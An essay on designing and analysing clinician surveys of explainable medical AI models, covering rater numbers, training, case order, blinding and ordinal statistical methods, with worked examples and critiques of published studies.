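The computer scientists expected doctors to be most confident after seeing everything except the training method, but doctors were more confident after four other sequences. When the evidence concerned a single patient, doctors gained a lot of confidence from changing the patient's features and seeing how the predicted risk changed, and only a little from learning whether the patient had survived, which is the opposite of what the computer scientists predicted.

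Fourteen doctors are very few for comparing so many sequences, and Lahav and colleagues were still recruiting in the hope of statistically significant results. They also asked about confidence rather than understanding, so we can't infer from the study how badly developers guess in general. But it doesn't support the assumption that they guess well, and we would expect them not to, because someone who has worked with SHAP for years no longer notices that the chart's horizontal axis has no clinical meaning. It is more useful for developers to check that each chart is correct before any clinician sees it.

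Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, including the one from Pavia. The median study had ten clinicians, and about two-thirds had ten or fewer. The reviewers rated any study with fewer than ten as being at high risk of bias, however good its design, and any with 10 to 19 as being at moderate risk at best. They concede that these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. The number of raters needed for a statistical test depends instead on the size of the difference between models. A large sample isn't enough by itself. The biggest study had 118 participants, but they were not experts, so it provides little evidence about clinicians.

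### A larger sample and what became of it

Stempfle, James and colleagues (2024) approached 214 clinicians at 29 French trauma centres in July and August 2024 for *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning*. They wanted to know how clinicians use transparent models when some of a patient's data are missing, which is common in trauma care because decisions can't wait for laboratory results. Trauma doctors helped write the questionnaire, and five others piloted it. It had 41 questions, in French and English, and took 20 to 25 minutes.

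Fifty-five people responded and 20 answered every question. The questions about specific models came in the second part, which typically had 20 to 23 answers per question. The comparison of models therefore depends on fewer than half of the respondents, though a paper could fairly call this a survey of 55 clinicians. Anyone judging such a paper should check how many answers each result is based on and how many people the team invited.

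The clinicians considered one patient with a missing value and three models that predicted haemorrhagic shock, which is caused by dangerous blood loss. The models were a point score, a logistic regression and a decision tree, all with similar accuracy. Of 23 clinicians, 15 "almost" trusted the point score, 13 fully or almost trusted the tree, and 15 were unsure about the regression or would rather not trust it.

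When the researchers offered the average haemoglobin level as a substitute for the missing one, nearly all the clinicians ignored it. One objected that each patient is unique. Most preferred to use their own judgement to estimate the value from the rest of the patient's condition. Fewer than 10% of choices went to a complex statistical method that researchers often use to fill gaps. Many clinicians also favoured "surrogate splits", in which a decision tree uses a related feature in place of the missing one. Some chose surrogate splits for the point score and the regression as well, where the technique has no sound basis. The form allowed this, so some of the clinicians who chose it may not have known what the option meant.

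Familiarity complicates the trust figures. Trauma staff use point scores routinely, and the questionnaire opened by asking about two that they knew, the Red Flag and ABC scores, partly as a warm-up. They had therefore just been thinking about one of the formats when they compared the three models. Stempfle and colleagues attribute the scepticism about regression partly to unfamiliarity. If a hospital wants a model that its present staff will accept, familiarity is an advantage and the ratings should include it. But the same ratings can't show that point scores are inherently easier to understand than regressions. To test that, the team should ask how often each rater has used each format, give all the formats the same warm-up, and report whether the ranking holds among people who know the formats equally well.

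Stempfle and colleagues also warn that busy clinicians selected themselves into the survey. Fourteen respondents used AI daily and felt able to explain all three models, while nine had little familiarity with decision trees and were dissatisfied with every model. If the daily AI users were more likely to finish the survey, they were overrepresented in the answers about models. A team can check this by comparing how those who finished and those who dropped out answered the background questions at the start.

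A claim about how clinicians understand a model generalises over both clinicians and patients, so it needs a reasonable number of each. The French survey had more clinicians than the Pavia one, but they all saw the same patient, so their answers may depend on something peculiar to that patient. In Pavia, ten clinicians covered 50 patients between them.

### Training the raters

Before the Pavia survey, every clinician watched a recorded video that explained the prediction task, the models' features, and how to read each type of explanation. This was sensible, because the ratings of a clinician who had never seen a SHAP chart would otherwise reflect their unfamiliarity with it.

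The video doesn't seem to have worked equally well for all three explanations. Two clinicians, one from each specialty, completed the survey while thinking aloud. The infectious disease specialist, who had at least ten years' experience, looked at a Bayesian network and said, "I have to take a course on this." Bergomi and colleagues acknowledge that inadequate instruction may partly explain the network's low ratings. The timing can't have helped, because the clinicians watched the video before they filled in a background questionnaire, and according to Orłowska the main survey came a few weeks after that.

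Training works better right before the survey, with equal time for each model. It should include a practice case for each type of explanation, with a question that has a right answer, such as which feature raised this patient's risk most. Raters who get it wrong can try another case before they go on. The number of attempts is also worth reporting, because a format that takes four attempts to learn is harder to understand than one that takes one, even if raters later give both a 5.

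A team should train raters no more thoroughly than the hospital will train its staff. An hour of tuition with a developer will produce high ratings, but those ratings will reflect training that most users never get.

Training can't make people take their time. Completion times in Pavia ranged from 6 to 85 minutes. Someone who finishes in 6 minutes has at most 12 seconds for each of the 30 explanations, including the time to read about the patient and enter two ratings. The two clinicians who thought aloud spent an average of 17 seconds looking at each SHAP chart, the type of explanation they read fastest. Thinking aloud slows people down, but 12 seconds is still very little. An online form can record the time spent on each page, and the team should decide before the survey on the minimum time for a response to count.

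### Choosing the cases

A developer who picks the examples will tend to pick ones where the explanation looks sensible. They may do this in good faith, because an odd-looking chart is easily mistaken for a bad illustration of the model when it is a good illustration of how the model works on that patient. To prevent this bias, the team should write down a sampling rule before anyone looks at the explanations, then draw patients at random from data the model has not trained on.

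Purely random sampling yields few wrong predictions. If a model is right 90% of the time, a random sample of ten patients has a $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, chance of including none. Many raters would then judge the explanations without seeing the model fail. Bergomi and colleagues avoided this by choosing five correct and five incorrect predictions for each clinician. Ud Din and colleagues found that only six of the 51 studies they reviewed explicitly tested safety, for instance by including wrong predictions on purpose.

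When a survey includes extra wrong predictions, its overall average no longer describes ordinary use. Suppose explanations get a mean rating of 5 when the prediction is right and 3 when it is wrong. If half the predictions are wrong, the average is 4.0, but for a model that is right 90% of the time, it would be 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8. The two separate means are more useful than either average. In this example, they also show that clinicians rate explanations lower when the prediction is wrong, as they should if the explanation lets them notice the error.

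The 86% agreement in Pavia looks different when broken down this way. The clinicians disagreed with 14 of the 100 predictions, and Orłowska reports that three of those were correct and 11 were wrong. So they accepted 47 of the 50 correct predictions and 39 of the 50 wrong ones (78%). They were slightly better at telling right from wrong than the overall figure suggests. Eight of the 11 errors they caught would have sent home a patient who needed a bed, and only three would have admitted someone unnecessarily. Doctors may watch more closely for the first kind of error because it is more dangerous.

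Bergomi and colleagues interpret the high agreement as a sign of possible over-reliance, and it may well be. But a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done with that patient during the pandemic. Some of these patients were borderline, according to the think-aloud interviews, and a good doctor with only a table of results might reasonably make the same choice as the model, so agreement with a "wrong" prediction about them is weak evidence of over-reliance. A team can ask a few independent clinicians, who don't see the predictions, to grade how clear-cut each case is. The survey should then include some wrong predictions about cases they graded as clear-cut.

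It also matters which rater gets which patients. The Pavia team matched each emergency clinician with an infectious disease clinician of similar experience, then gave both the same ten patients in the same order. That makes the comparison between specialties fair. The comparison by experience is much weaker, because each pair had a different set of patients. In two pairs both clinicians had less than ten years' experience, in two both had more, and only one pair had one of each. Experienced clinicians liked SHAP and AraucanaXAI almost equally (48% and 44%), and agreement with the predictions tended to rise with experience, but both findings could be due to which patients the experienced clinicians got. Giving each set of patients to one junior and one senior clinician could have ruled this out, but would have somewhat weakened the comparison between specialties. Giving all ten clinicians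 the same patients would have kept differences between patients from affecting either comparison.

### Correct predictions first

Bergomi and colleagues showed each clinician in Pavia the five correct predictions before the five wrong ones, so that early errors would not prejudice the clinician against the explanations. They cite an experiment in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020), in which people reviewed a simulated system for identifying insects and other arthropods. Its explanations were highlighted images prepared by an entomologist, and 19 of its 40 answers were correct. Half the participants saw all the correct answers first, and half saw all the errors first.

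Among people who had studied entomology, those who saw the errors first trusted the system significantly less on average, even though everyone saw the same 40 images. Many never came to trust it. One noticed that the system improved towards the end but wrote that its earlier mistakes had been "too scandalous". Order didn't significantly affect the trust of novices, who mostly couldn't spot the errors. Clinicians rating a clinical model are more like the entomologists, so the concern in Pavia was reasonable.

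But in the same experiment, putting the correct answers first led to higher average trust in the system than the reverse order did, even though its performance was exactly the same. A survey that begins with five correct answers is likely to inflate ratings of the explanations, and the trust clinicians build over those cases may make them readier to accept the errors that follow. The Pavia order may therefore have contributed to the over-reliance that the paper warns about.

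It also makes the second half of the survey hard to interpret. Every prediction from the sixth patient on was wrong, but by then clinicians were also more practised and more tired, so any of these could explain a change in their ratings or attention. The emergency doctor who thought aloud began to spend longer on patients' details at the sixth case, perhaps because the doctor sensed something wrong with the prediction, or because the patients were harder to judge.

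The usual remedy is to mix correct and incorrect predictions in random order, with a different order for each rater. The practice cases can include one correct and one incorrect prediction, so that raters don't form a bad first impression by chance. Nourani and colleagues suggested something similar for introducing real systems to experts, but had not tested it.

### Three explanations at once

The clinicians in Pavia said whether they agreed with each prediction after seeing all three explanations. If a SHAP chart persuaded a doctor to accept a wrong prediction while the Bayesian network raised doubts, the survey recorded only that the doctor agreed. Bergomi and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't separate the effects of the three methods. They recommend recording the clinician's decision before and after each explanation.

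The ratings are also subject to a carry-over effect. A doctor who reads a SHAP chart before a tree for the same patient already knows which features matter, so the tree seems clearer than it would on its own. The team randomised the order of the explanations, so no method was always last, but each rating still depended partly on what came before it. The ratings therefore apply to explanations read in threes, and clinicians would never read them that way on a ward.

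One alternative is to divide the raters into three groups and show each group a single method. This removes carry-over, but it makes the result depend on who is in which group, because clinicians use rating scales very differently. Some in Pavia gave nearly the same score to everything, and even the matched pairs showed poor agreement, measured by weighted kappa. With three or four people in a group, one severe rater could determine which method scores highest. When each clinician rates every method, a severe rater lowers all the scores together, so the methods can still be compared.

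A better compromise for a small survey is to have every clinician see every model, but never two models on the same patient. The team divides the patients into three sets of similar difficulty, and the raters into six groups. Here is a complete plan for models A, B and C:

| Raters | First set of patients | Second set of patients | Third set of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
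| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |
| Group 4 | A | C | B |
| Group 5 | B | A | C |
| Group 6 | C | B | A |

Groups 1 to 3 form a Latin square, an arrangement in which each model appears exactly once in every row and every column. Each model therefore appears in each position, and with each set of patients, equally often. Suppose tired raters score the last set 0.6 points lower. If everyone saw the models in the order A, B, C, only C's score would drop. In the Latin square, every model comes last for a third of the raters, so each loses 0.2 points on average and the differences between their average scores don't change.

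Three groups are not enough to deal with carry-over, though. In groups 1 to 3, B comes straight after A twice and never straight before it. If A is so confusing that any model would seem clear after it, B's ratings will be unfairly high. Groups 4 to 6 use the reverse sequences, so across all six groups every model directly follows every other model exactly twice. Each group needs the same number of raters, so the total must be a multiple of six, such as 12 or 18.

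This plan also solves the reliance problem, because each prediction comes with only one model's explanation and any agreement can be attributed to that model. The team should still balance the sets so that clinicians see about the same number of errors from each model, since models make mistakes on different patients. Some carry-over also lasts longer than one step. Someone who has worked through a point score may read every later model with its features in mind. As a check, the team can compare the models using only each rater's first set, which no earlier set could have influenced. That comparison will be much less precise, but a reversed ranking would still indicate a problem.

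### Hiding whose model it is

Clinicians who rate a colleague's model may want to be kind. This was a risk in the Pavia study because members of the hospital's emergency and infectious disease units, where the raters worked, co-wrote the paper. One of the three methods, AraucanaXAI, was the team's own, and the paper does not mention hiding this from the raters. AraucanaXAI came second to SHAP, so loyalty didn't decide the result, though it could have narrowed the gap.

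Researchers can also influence ratings unintentionally. When the infectious disease specialist said she needed a course to follow the Bayesian network, the researcher in the room told her that almost everyone had had the same problem. This reassured her, but it also revealed that the other raters disliked the network, and she may have had more of its diagrams left to rate. Under the protocol, the researcher was supposed to speak only if the clinician fell silent for about ten seconds.

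Some precautions take little effort. Someone from outside the development team can run the sessions and collect the answers anonymously. The models can have neutral labels such as A, B and C, and whoever analyses the ratings can use those labels until the analysis is finished. Complete blinding is often impossible because raters can tell a point score from a SHAP chart, but they don't need to know which model the team built. The form can end by asking them to guess which one it was. If most guess correctly, the paper should report that the blinding failed.

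Unequal presentation is harder to fix than unequal labels. The emergency doctor complained that the reasoning in the Bayesian network was difficult to follow because its lines had no arrows. The AraucanaXAI trees treated yes-or-no findings as numbers, so a patient without breathing difficulty appeared as "less than 0.5", and the infectious disease specialist could not reconcile this with the label "false" beside it. Both complaints were about how the models were displayed, and a designer could have fixed these problems in a few hours, but they probably lowered the methods' ratings.

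The difference can be larger when the formats have little in common, like the four compared in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025): LIME, highlighted passages, similar past patients and explanations written by a language model. At a minimum, each model's display should use the same feature names and units and show about the same number of features. The team should also spend as much time improving the rival models' displays as its own, which rarely happens without planning. If one model can be shown in two formats, such as a regression shown to some raters as an equation and to others as a points table, the gap between its two ratings gives a rough idea of how much the format affects ratings. If a model leads a rival by less than that gap, the lead may be due to format alone.

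## Scoring the ratings and comparing models

After a survey, the team compares the models' ratings to determine whether clinicians found one model easier to understand than another. Most papers compare the averages. Averages are easy to report, but they rely on an assumption about the scale that the team can't confirm from the ratings.

### Means, medians and shares

Likert ratings are ordinal, so their order is known but the distances between them are not. A clinician may move easily from "moderately sure" to "very sure" but hardly ever choose "completely sure", yet a mean treats the two steps as the same size. Suppose four clinicians all give model X a 5 out of 7, while model Y gets 4, 4, 4 and 7. X has the higher mean, 5 against 4.75. But if clinicians save the 7 for something exceptional, it may be more accurate to score it as 9. The same answers would then give Y the higher mean, 5.25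 against 5.

Liddell and Kruschke showed in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that treating ordinal ratings as evenly spaced can produce false positives, hide real differences and reverse the order of two groups. Defenders of means reply that t-tests and similar methods have performed well in decades of studies. In clinician surveys, we think a mean is most likely to mislead when ratings cluster at one end of the scale, or when raters disagree about one model but agree about another.

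A median depends only on the order of the ratings, but it discards information about their spread. Five ratings of 5 have the same median as 1, 2, 5, 7 and 7. With an even number of raters, the usual median is the average of the two middle ratings, and if those differ, averaging them still requires the assumption of equal steps.

The share of high ratings is the easiest summary to read, but also the easiest to manipulate, because it depends on which ratings count as high. In the blood-cell survey, agreement was 96.9% if "somewhat agree" is included and 78.4% if it isn't. A team should choose the cut-off before it sees the data.

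That survey also had a ceiling effect. With more than three-quarters of the answers already at the top of the scale, a better explanation had almost no room to score higher. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) reanalyses a study of virtual-reality training with the same problem, in which 53 of 102 people rated the usefulness of their training 5 out of 5. If two models both get such ratings, a finding of "no difference" may only mean that the scale could not capture one. No analysis can recover the missing information, so the team has to catch the problem in the pilot and write a more demanding item.

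A paper should report how many clinicians chose each point on the scale for each model, along with whatever summary it uses, so that readers can calculate any other summary they prefer. For three models and a seven-point item, these counts fit in a table with three rows.

### A worked comparison

The table below shows how six imaginary clinicians rated models A, B and C from 1 to 7. The last three columns rank each clinician's ratings, with 3 for the highest. Tied models each get the average of the ranks they would have taken.

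| Clinician | A | B | C | Rank of A | Rank of B | Rank of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Median or rank sum | 6 | 5 | 4 | 17.5 | 11 | 7.5 |

The means for A, B and C are 5.83, 4.83 and 4.00, in the same order as the medians. Any spacing of the scale that keeps its points in order would rank the means the same way, because at every cut-off from "2 or more" to "7", at least as many clinicians rated A that high as B, and at least as many rated B that high as C. This check takes a minute and resolves most disagreements about whether a team should have averaged its ratings.

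The next step is to find out whether six people could easily have produced this pattern by chance. The Friedman test uses only the ranks within each clinician, so it doesn't matter that clinician 5 is much harsher than clinician 2. With $n$ clinicians, $k$ models and rank sums $R_j$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12}{nk(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j^2 - 3n(k+1)$$

The squared rank sums add up to 483.5, so this is $\frac{12}{72} \times 483.5 - 72 = 8.58$. Ties make the statistic too small. To correct for them, we divide by

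$$1 - \frac{\sum (t^3 - t)}{n(k^3 - k)}$$

where $t$ is the number of models in each tie. Two clinicians have a two-way tie, and each tie contributes $2^3 - 2 = 6$, so the divisor is $1 - 12/144 = 0.917$. The corrected statistic is 9.36. Compared with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, it has a p-value of about 0.009.

(The chi-squared distribution is only an approximation, and a rough one for six raters. The exact method is to shuffle each clinician's three ratings in every possible way. Of the 46,656 arrangements, 216 give a statistic at least this large, so the exact p-value is about 0.005.)

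So the clinicians probably don't find all three models equally easy to understand. The Friedman test doesn't identify which models differ, so most teams then compare the models in pairs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test takes the difference between each clinician's ratings of two models, ranks the differences by size, and compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones. If there were no real difference between the models, each clinician's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and the probability that all six had the same sign would be 2 in 64, or 0.031.

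With six raters, the smallest two-sided p-value that an exact sign test or Wilcoxon signed-rank test can produce is 0.031. Comparing three models in pairs takes three tests, which at the 0.05 level have up to a 15% chance of at least one false positive. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each pair needs a p-value below 0.0167. Six raters cannot produce a p-value that low, whatever ratings they give.

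| Pair | First model higher | Tied | Second model higher | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 |
| A and B | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.063 |
| B and C | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

With exactly three models, though, Bonferroni is stricter than necessary. A team can run the Friedman test first and, only if it is significant, test each pair at 0.05. If all three models are equal, a false positive requires a significant Friedman result, which happens at most 5% of the time. If only two are equal, only one pair can give a false positive, and it is tested at 0.05. Under this rule, the six clinicians rated A significantly higher than C, and the other two comparisons are undecided. The team has to choose the rule in advance, and the rule doesn't guarantee the 5% limit with four or more models, because two separate pairs could be equal.

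The Wilcoxon test also assumes equal steps between ratings, because, as Syiem and Velloso point out, it subtracts one rating from another before ranking. They reviewed 94 papers from the 2024 meeting of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and found that the Wilcoxon test was the most common follow-up to a Friedman test. Many teams therefore made an assumption in the follow-up that they had avoided in the first test. The sign test doesn't need this assumption, because it only counts how many clinicians rated each model higher. For A and C, it gives the same p-value as the Wilcoxon test, 0.031.

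### How many raters a comparison needs

Seven clinicians who all preferred the same model would just pass the Bonferroni threshold for three models, with a p-value of 0.016. The number of clinicians needed rises slowly with more models. Seven formats make 21 pairs, for which ten unanimous clinicians would be enough.

Clinicians are seldom unanimous. If three-quarters of the clinicians in a specialty find A easier to understand than B, most people would consider that a large difference. But with ten raters, the typical number in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, a sign test at the 0.05 level has only a 24% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 30 raters, or about 40 if the test is corrected for three pairwise comparisons. A survey of ten clinicians will therefore usually miss a difference of the size that most teams hope to report, though it can still detect very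 large differences and show why people dislike a chart.

For the same reason, a small survey that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that two models are equally understandable. Developers often want to claim that they are, because it would mean they could use a more accurate model without losing interpretability. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, asked 57 students to rate how easily they could understand and explain several models' predictions. The models included a linear one with seven features and one with six readable parts plus a black-box term that supplied 10% of the prediction. These two received similar ratings, and the researchers concluded that the partly opaque model was almost as understandable as the linear one.

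They may be right about students of analytics. To support a claim of no meaningful difference, a team should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say half a point, and then show that the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. With ten clinicians, the interval will almost always be too wide.

### Checking the figures in CHiRPE

Readers can check some of a paper's statistics with simple arithmetic. The main result of *CHiRPE* holds up under such a check, although the figures contain mistakes. The CHiRPE system predicts a young person's risk of psychosis from an interview transcript. In the main survey, 28 clinical experts rated seven explanation formats from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable). Only five clinicians answered the supplementary questions on clinical reasoning.

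The paper reports F(6, 28) = 26.485 from a repeated-measures ANOVA, which tests whether several averages differ when the same people gave all the ratings. The 6 is the number of formats minus one. The 28 is the error degrees of freedom, which reflects the amount of independent information about random variation in the answers. When $n$ people each rate $k$ formats, the error degrees of freedom should be $(k-1)(n-1)$, which is 6 × 27 = 162 for 28 raters and 6 × 4 = 24 for five.

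The questionnaire asked everyone to rate all seven formats, so 28 is the wrong value. It would be correct if seven separate groups of five people had each seen one format, because 35 − 7 = 28. Most likely, someone entered the number of raters where the degrees of freedom belonged. An F of 26 has a p-value far below 0.001 in any of these cases, so the clinicians almost certainly rated some formats higher than others. The mistake could have changed the conclusion if the F had been 2.5.

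The mean reported for the single narrative, 4.08, is impossible if all 28 people gave whole-number ratings. The nearest possible means are 114/28, which rounds to 4.07, and 115/28, which rounds to 4.11. Either 4.08 is a misprint or at least two people skipped that format. Skipped ratings would matter because a standard repeated-measures ANOVA excludes anyone with a missing rating.

The team then compared the formats in pairs, using t-tests with the Holm correction. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests (here 21), the next smallest with 0.05 divided by 20, and so on until a p-value is above its threshold. Any difference that is significant under Bonferroni is also significant under Holm, and sometimes others are too, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni.

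All four formats with text summaries scored significantly higher than the word-level plots (mean 2.18) and the highlighted transcripts (2.50). The four did not differ significantly from one another, but the abstract singles out the combination of a graph and a narrative. That combination had the highest mean, 4.32, compared with 4.25 for single sentences taken from the interview summary, or 121 points against 119 in total across 28 people. The written comments are better evidence for the combination, since six of 20 asked for graphs and text together, though four asked for something more concise.

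### Many answers from each clinician

In most surveys each clinician rates several patients, so the ratings are not independent. The ten clinicians in Pavia each rated ten patients, giving 100 ratings of every explanation method on each statement, but a clinician who is generous about the first patient will probably be generous about the other nine.

The design effect measures how much this repetition costs. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single rating, $m$ the number of ratings per clinician, and $\rho$ the correlation between two ratings by the same clinician. The sum of one clinician's ratings has a variance of $m\sigma^2$ from the individual ratings plus $m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$ from the correlations between them. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the clinician's mean:

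$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

If the ratings were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$, so the expression in brackets is the factor by which the repetition inflates the variance. Dividing the number of ratings by this factor gives the effective sample size. If $\rho$ were 0.5 in a survey like the one in Pavia, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 100 ratings would be equivalent to about 18 independent ones.

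If the team doubled the number of patients per clinician, the design effect would rise to 10.5 and the 200 ratings would have an effective sample size of 19. Doubling the number of clinicians instead, with ten patients each, would give an effective sample size of 36. Extra patients make the result less dependent on a few unusual cases, but they can't make up for a shortage of raters.

For a comparison between models, $\rho$ should be the correlation between a clinician's *differences*. Taking differences removes a clinician's general tendency to rate generously, but not their preference for one kind of model. The emergency clinicians in Pavia liked decision trees more than their colleagues did, and someone who prefers a tree for one patient will tend to prefer it for the next. An ordinary t-test on 100 differences doesn't account for this correlation, so its p-value is too small. A simple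 alternative is to average each clinician's differences first and analyse the ten averages, though this treats the steps of the scale as equal and loses any information about the patients.

### An ordinal model for ratings

A cumulative link mixed model accounts for both the ordinal scale and the repeated answers. It assumes that clinicians have a continuous, unobservable sense of how well they understand a learned model, and that they choose a rating according to where that sense falls among a series of cutpoints. In Syiem and Velloso's example, if 10% of people choose 1 and the underlying sense follows a standard normal distribution, the cutpoint between 1 and 2 is −1.28, because 10% of the distribution lies below that value. If another 15% choose 2, the next cutpoint is −0.67, with 25% below it. The cutpoints are estimated from the data, so they need not be evenly spaced.

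For a survey in which clinicians rate several models on several patients, the formula is

$$P(Y_{mrc} \le k) = \Phi(\tau_k - \beta_m - u_r - v_c)$$

The left side is the probability that clinician $r$ gives model $m$ a rating of $k$ or lower on case $c$. $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, which turns a position on the hidden scale into a probability. The other terms are as follows:

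- $\tau_k$ is the cutpoint between ratings $k$ and $k+1$. A seven-point item has six of them.
- $\beta_m$ is the effect of the model, and it is what the survey is for. One model serves as the reference, with an effect of 0, and a positive value for another means that it tends to get higher ratings.
- $u_r$ is the generosity of the rater. The values follow a normal distribution around 0, and its variance shows how much clinicians differ.
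- $v_c$ is the same kind of term for the case. It is positive for patients whose predictions are easy to follow with any model.

Suppose a five-point item has cutpoints at −2, −1, 0 and 1. For an average clinician and an average case, the reference model has a 16% chance of getting a 5, and a second model with $\beta = 0.5$ has a 31% chance. For a generous clinician with $u = 1$, the chances are 50% and 69%. The second model is shifted by 0.5 on the hidden scale for both clinicians, but its chance of a 5 is higher than the reference model's by 15 percentage points for the average clinician and 19 for the generous one.

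Most surveys need one more term, $w_{mr}$, for a particular clinician's preference for a particular model. Without it, the analysis counts ten answers from a doctor who likes decision trees as ten independent pieces of evidence that trees are better. This is the same mistake as running the t-test on 100 differences, and it is easy to make even in an analysis that looks more sophisticated.

The formula also assumes that switching models moves everyone's feeling by the same amount and leaves its spread unchanged. A model that half the clinicians love and half find baffling breaks this assumption. Software can estimate a separate spread for each model, but then the order of the averages may depend on how we choose to stretch the hidden scale. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) describes this problem as similar to the one ordinal models were meant to solve. Comparing the models at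 every cut-off, as in the worked example, is a good safeguard here too. If one model is ahead at some cut-offs and behind at others, the paper should report that the model divides clinicians, without claiming that it is better or worse on average.

Few researchers use these models. Syiem and Velloso found them in ten of the hundreds of analyses of ordinal data in the CHI papers. They show how to fit the models with a free package for the statistical language R, and Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on Bayesian versions. The method suits short scales. A slider from 0 to 100 would have far too many cutpoints to estimate, as *A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models* (2023) warns. The method also needs more data than the worked example contains, because six people with one rating per model are not enough to estimate how much clinicians vary.

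The choice of statistical method can change a paper's conclusion. In the virtual-reality study, the original researchers ran ANOVAs on nine workload ratings and found no significant differences between the training methods. Syiem and Velloso used ordinal models and found two, in physical demand and stress. That isn't strong evidence that the ordinal analysis was correct, because nine ratings with three comparisons each make 27 tests. Even if the training methods were identical, we would expect one or two p-values below 0.05. The two they found were 0.019 and 0.037, and neither would survive a correction for 27 tests.

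### Choosing between two models

Clinicians can also look at two models and choose the one they understand better. Because they don't use a rating scale, the results don't depend on how generously or harshly each clinician rates, and no maximum score limits them. The 18 clinicians who compared scoring systems written by language-model agents used this method.

The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It gives each model a strength $s$ and assumes that

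$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

Suppose clinicians make 60 choices for each pair. They choose A over B 40 times, so the odds for A are 2 to 1. They choose B over C 36 times, so the odds for B are 1.5 to 1. If C has a strength of 1, B has 1.5 and A has 3. The model then predicts that A beats C with odds of 3 to 1, or 45 times out of 60. If clinicians choose A over C 45 times, a single scale of understandability describes their choices well. If they choose A only 30 times, the scale describes their choices poorly, and a ranking based on it would be misleading. They may be judging different pairs by different qualities, such as brevity in one and familiarity in another.

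The strengths are only relative. One of two models still wins when clinicians can't make sense of either, so a survey that uses choices should also include at least one ordinary rating or, better, a test. Repeated choices by the same clinician are correlated, as repeated ratings are, so the design effect applies to them too. In a small survey, a model may never lose, and its best-fitting strength is then infinite. No clinician in the worked example rated A below another model, so A might never have lost if they had made choices instead. Statisticians deal with this by pulling extreme strengths towards the average, which gives a usable number but adds an assumption.

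The workload grows quickly too, from three pairs for three models to 28 pairs for eight. Clinicians don't have to see every pair, as long as the pairs they do see connect all the models.

### Anchoring vignettes

Severe and generous raters can still distort a comparison when different people rate different models, or when a team compares two hospitals. If cardiologists give one model an average rating of 5 and surgeons give another an average of 4, the surgeons may simply be stricter.

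Political scientists developed anchoring vignettes to deal with this problem in surveys across countries. Everyone rates the same short descriptions of imaginary people as well as themselves. For a survey about a risk model, the team could use two:

> Dr Novak can name the finding that raised this patient's risk most, but can't say what would happen to the risk if that finding were normal.

> Dr Silva can name the finding and can also estimate the new risk to within a few percentage points.

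Clinicians rate how well each of these doctors understands the model, on the same scale as their own understanding. Suppose two clinicians both give themselves a 5 out of 7. The first gives Novak a 3 and Silva a 6, so the 5 falls between them. The second gives Novak a 2 and Silva a 4, so the 5 is above both. The analyst replaces each self-rating with its position relative to the clinician's ratings of the two doctors: below Novak, equal to Novak, between the two, equal to Silva, or above Silva. The second clinician is therefore scored as understanding the model better than the first.

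The correction works only if clinicians judge the imaginary doctors by the same standard as themselves and all read the descriptions in roughly the same way. The first condition is the more doubtful, since people may well be kinder to themselves. Vignettes also can't correct a mistaken belief. A clinician who wrongly expects to estimate the new risk as well as Dr Silva will still claim to match her. (A clinician who rates Novak above Silva has probably misread something, so the vignettes also serve as a check on attention.)

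### Composite scores

Some teams combine clinicians' ratings with accuracy or simplicity in a single score. Each step in building the score can change which model ranks first.

A 2022 competition in symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, had a track on forecasting COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York State. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) reports that an infectious disease expert rated the formulas from 1 to 5 on the statement "I trust this model". The final score was the harmonic mean of accuracy, simplicity and the expert's trust rating. The uDSR algorithm won with 5.75, ahead of QLattice with 5.21.

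The harmonic mean of three numbers is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and it can't exceed three times the smallest number. Accuracy was an R², which is at most 1, so the raw values couldn't have produced a score above 3, and the reported score was 5.75. The organisers must have converted the values to ranks first, as the rules on the competition's website, SRBench, specify for another track. Ranking removes the size of the differences, so a formula gains as much from being slightly more accurate than its nearest rival as from being far more accurate.

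The organisers chose the harmonic mean because a weak result on any one measure lowers it sharply. Suppose eight algorithms compete and the best on each measure gets an 8. An algorithm with ranks of 8, 8 and 2 has an ordinary mean of 6 and a harmonic mean of 4. One with three 5s scores 5 on both, so it loses under the ordinary mean but wins under the harmonic mean. Favouring consistent results is a reasonable preference, but the clinical users of a model might not share it.

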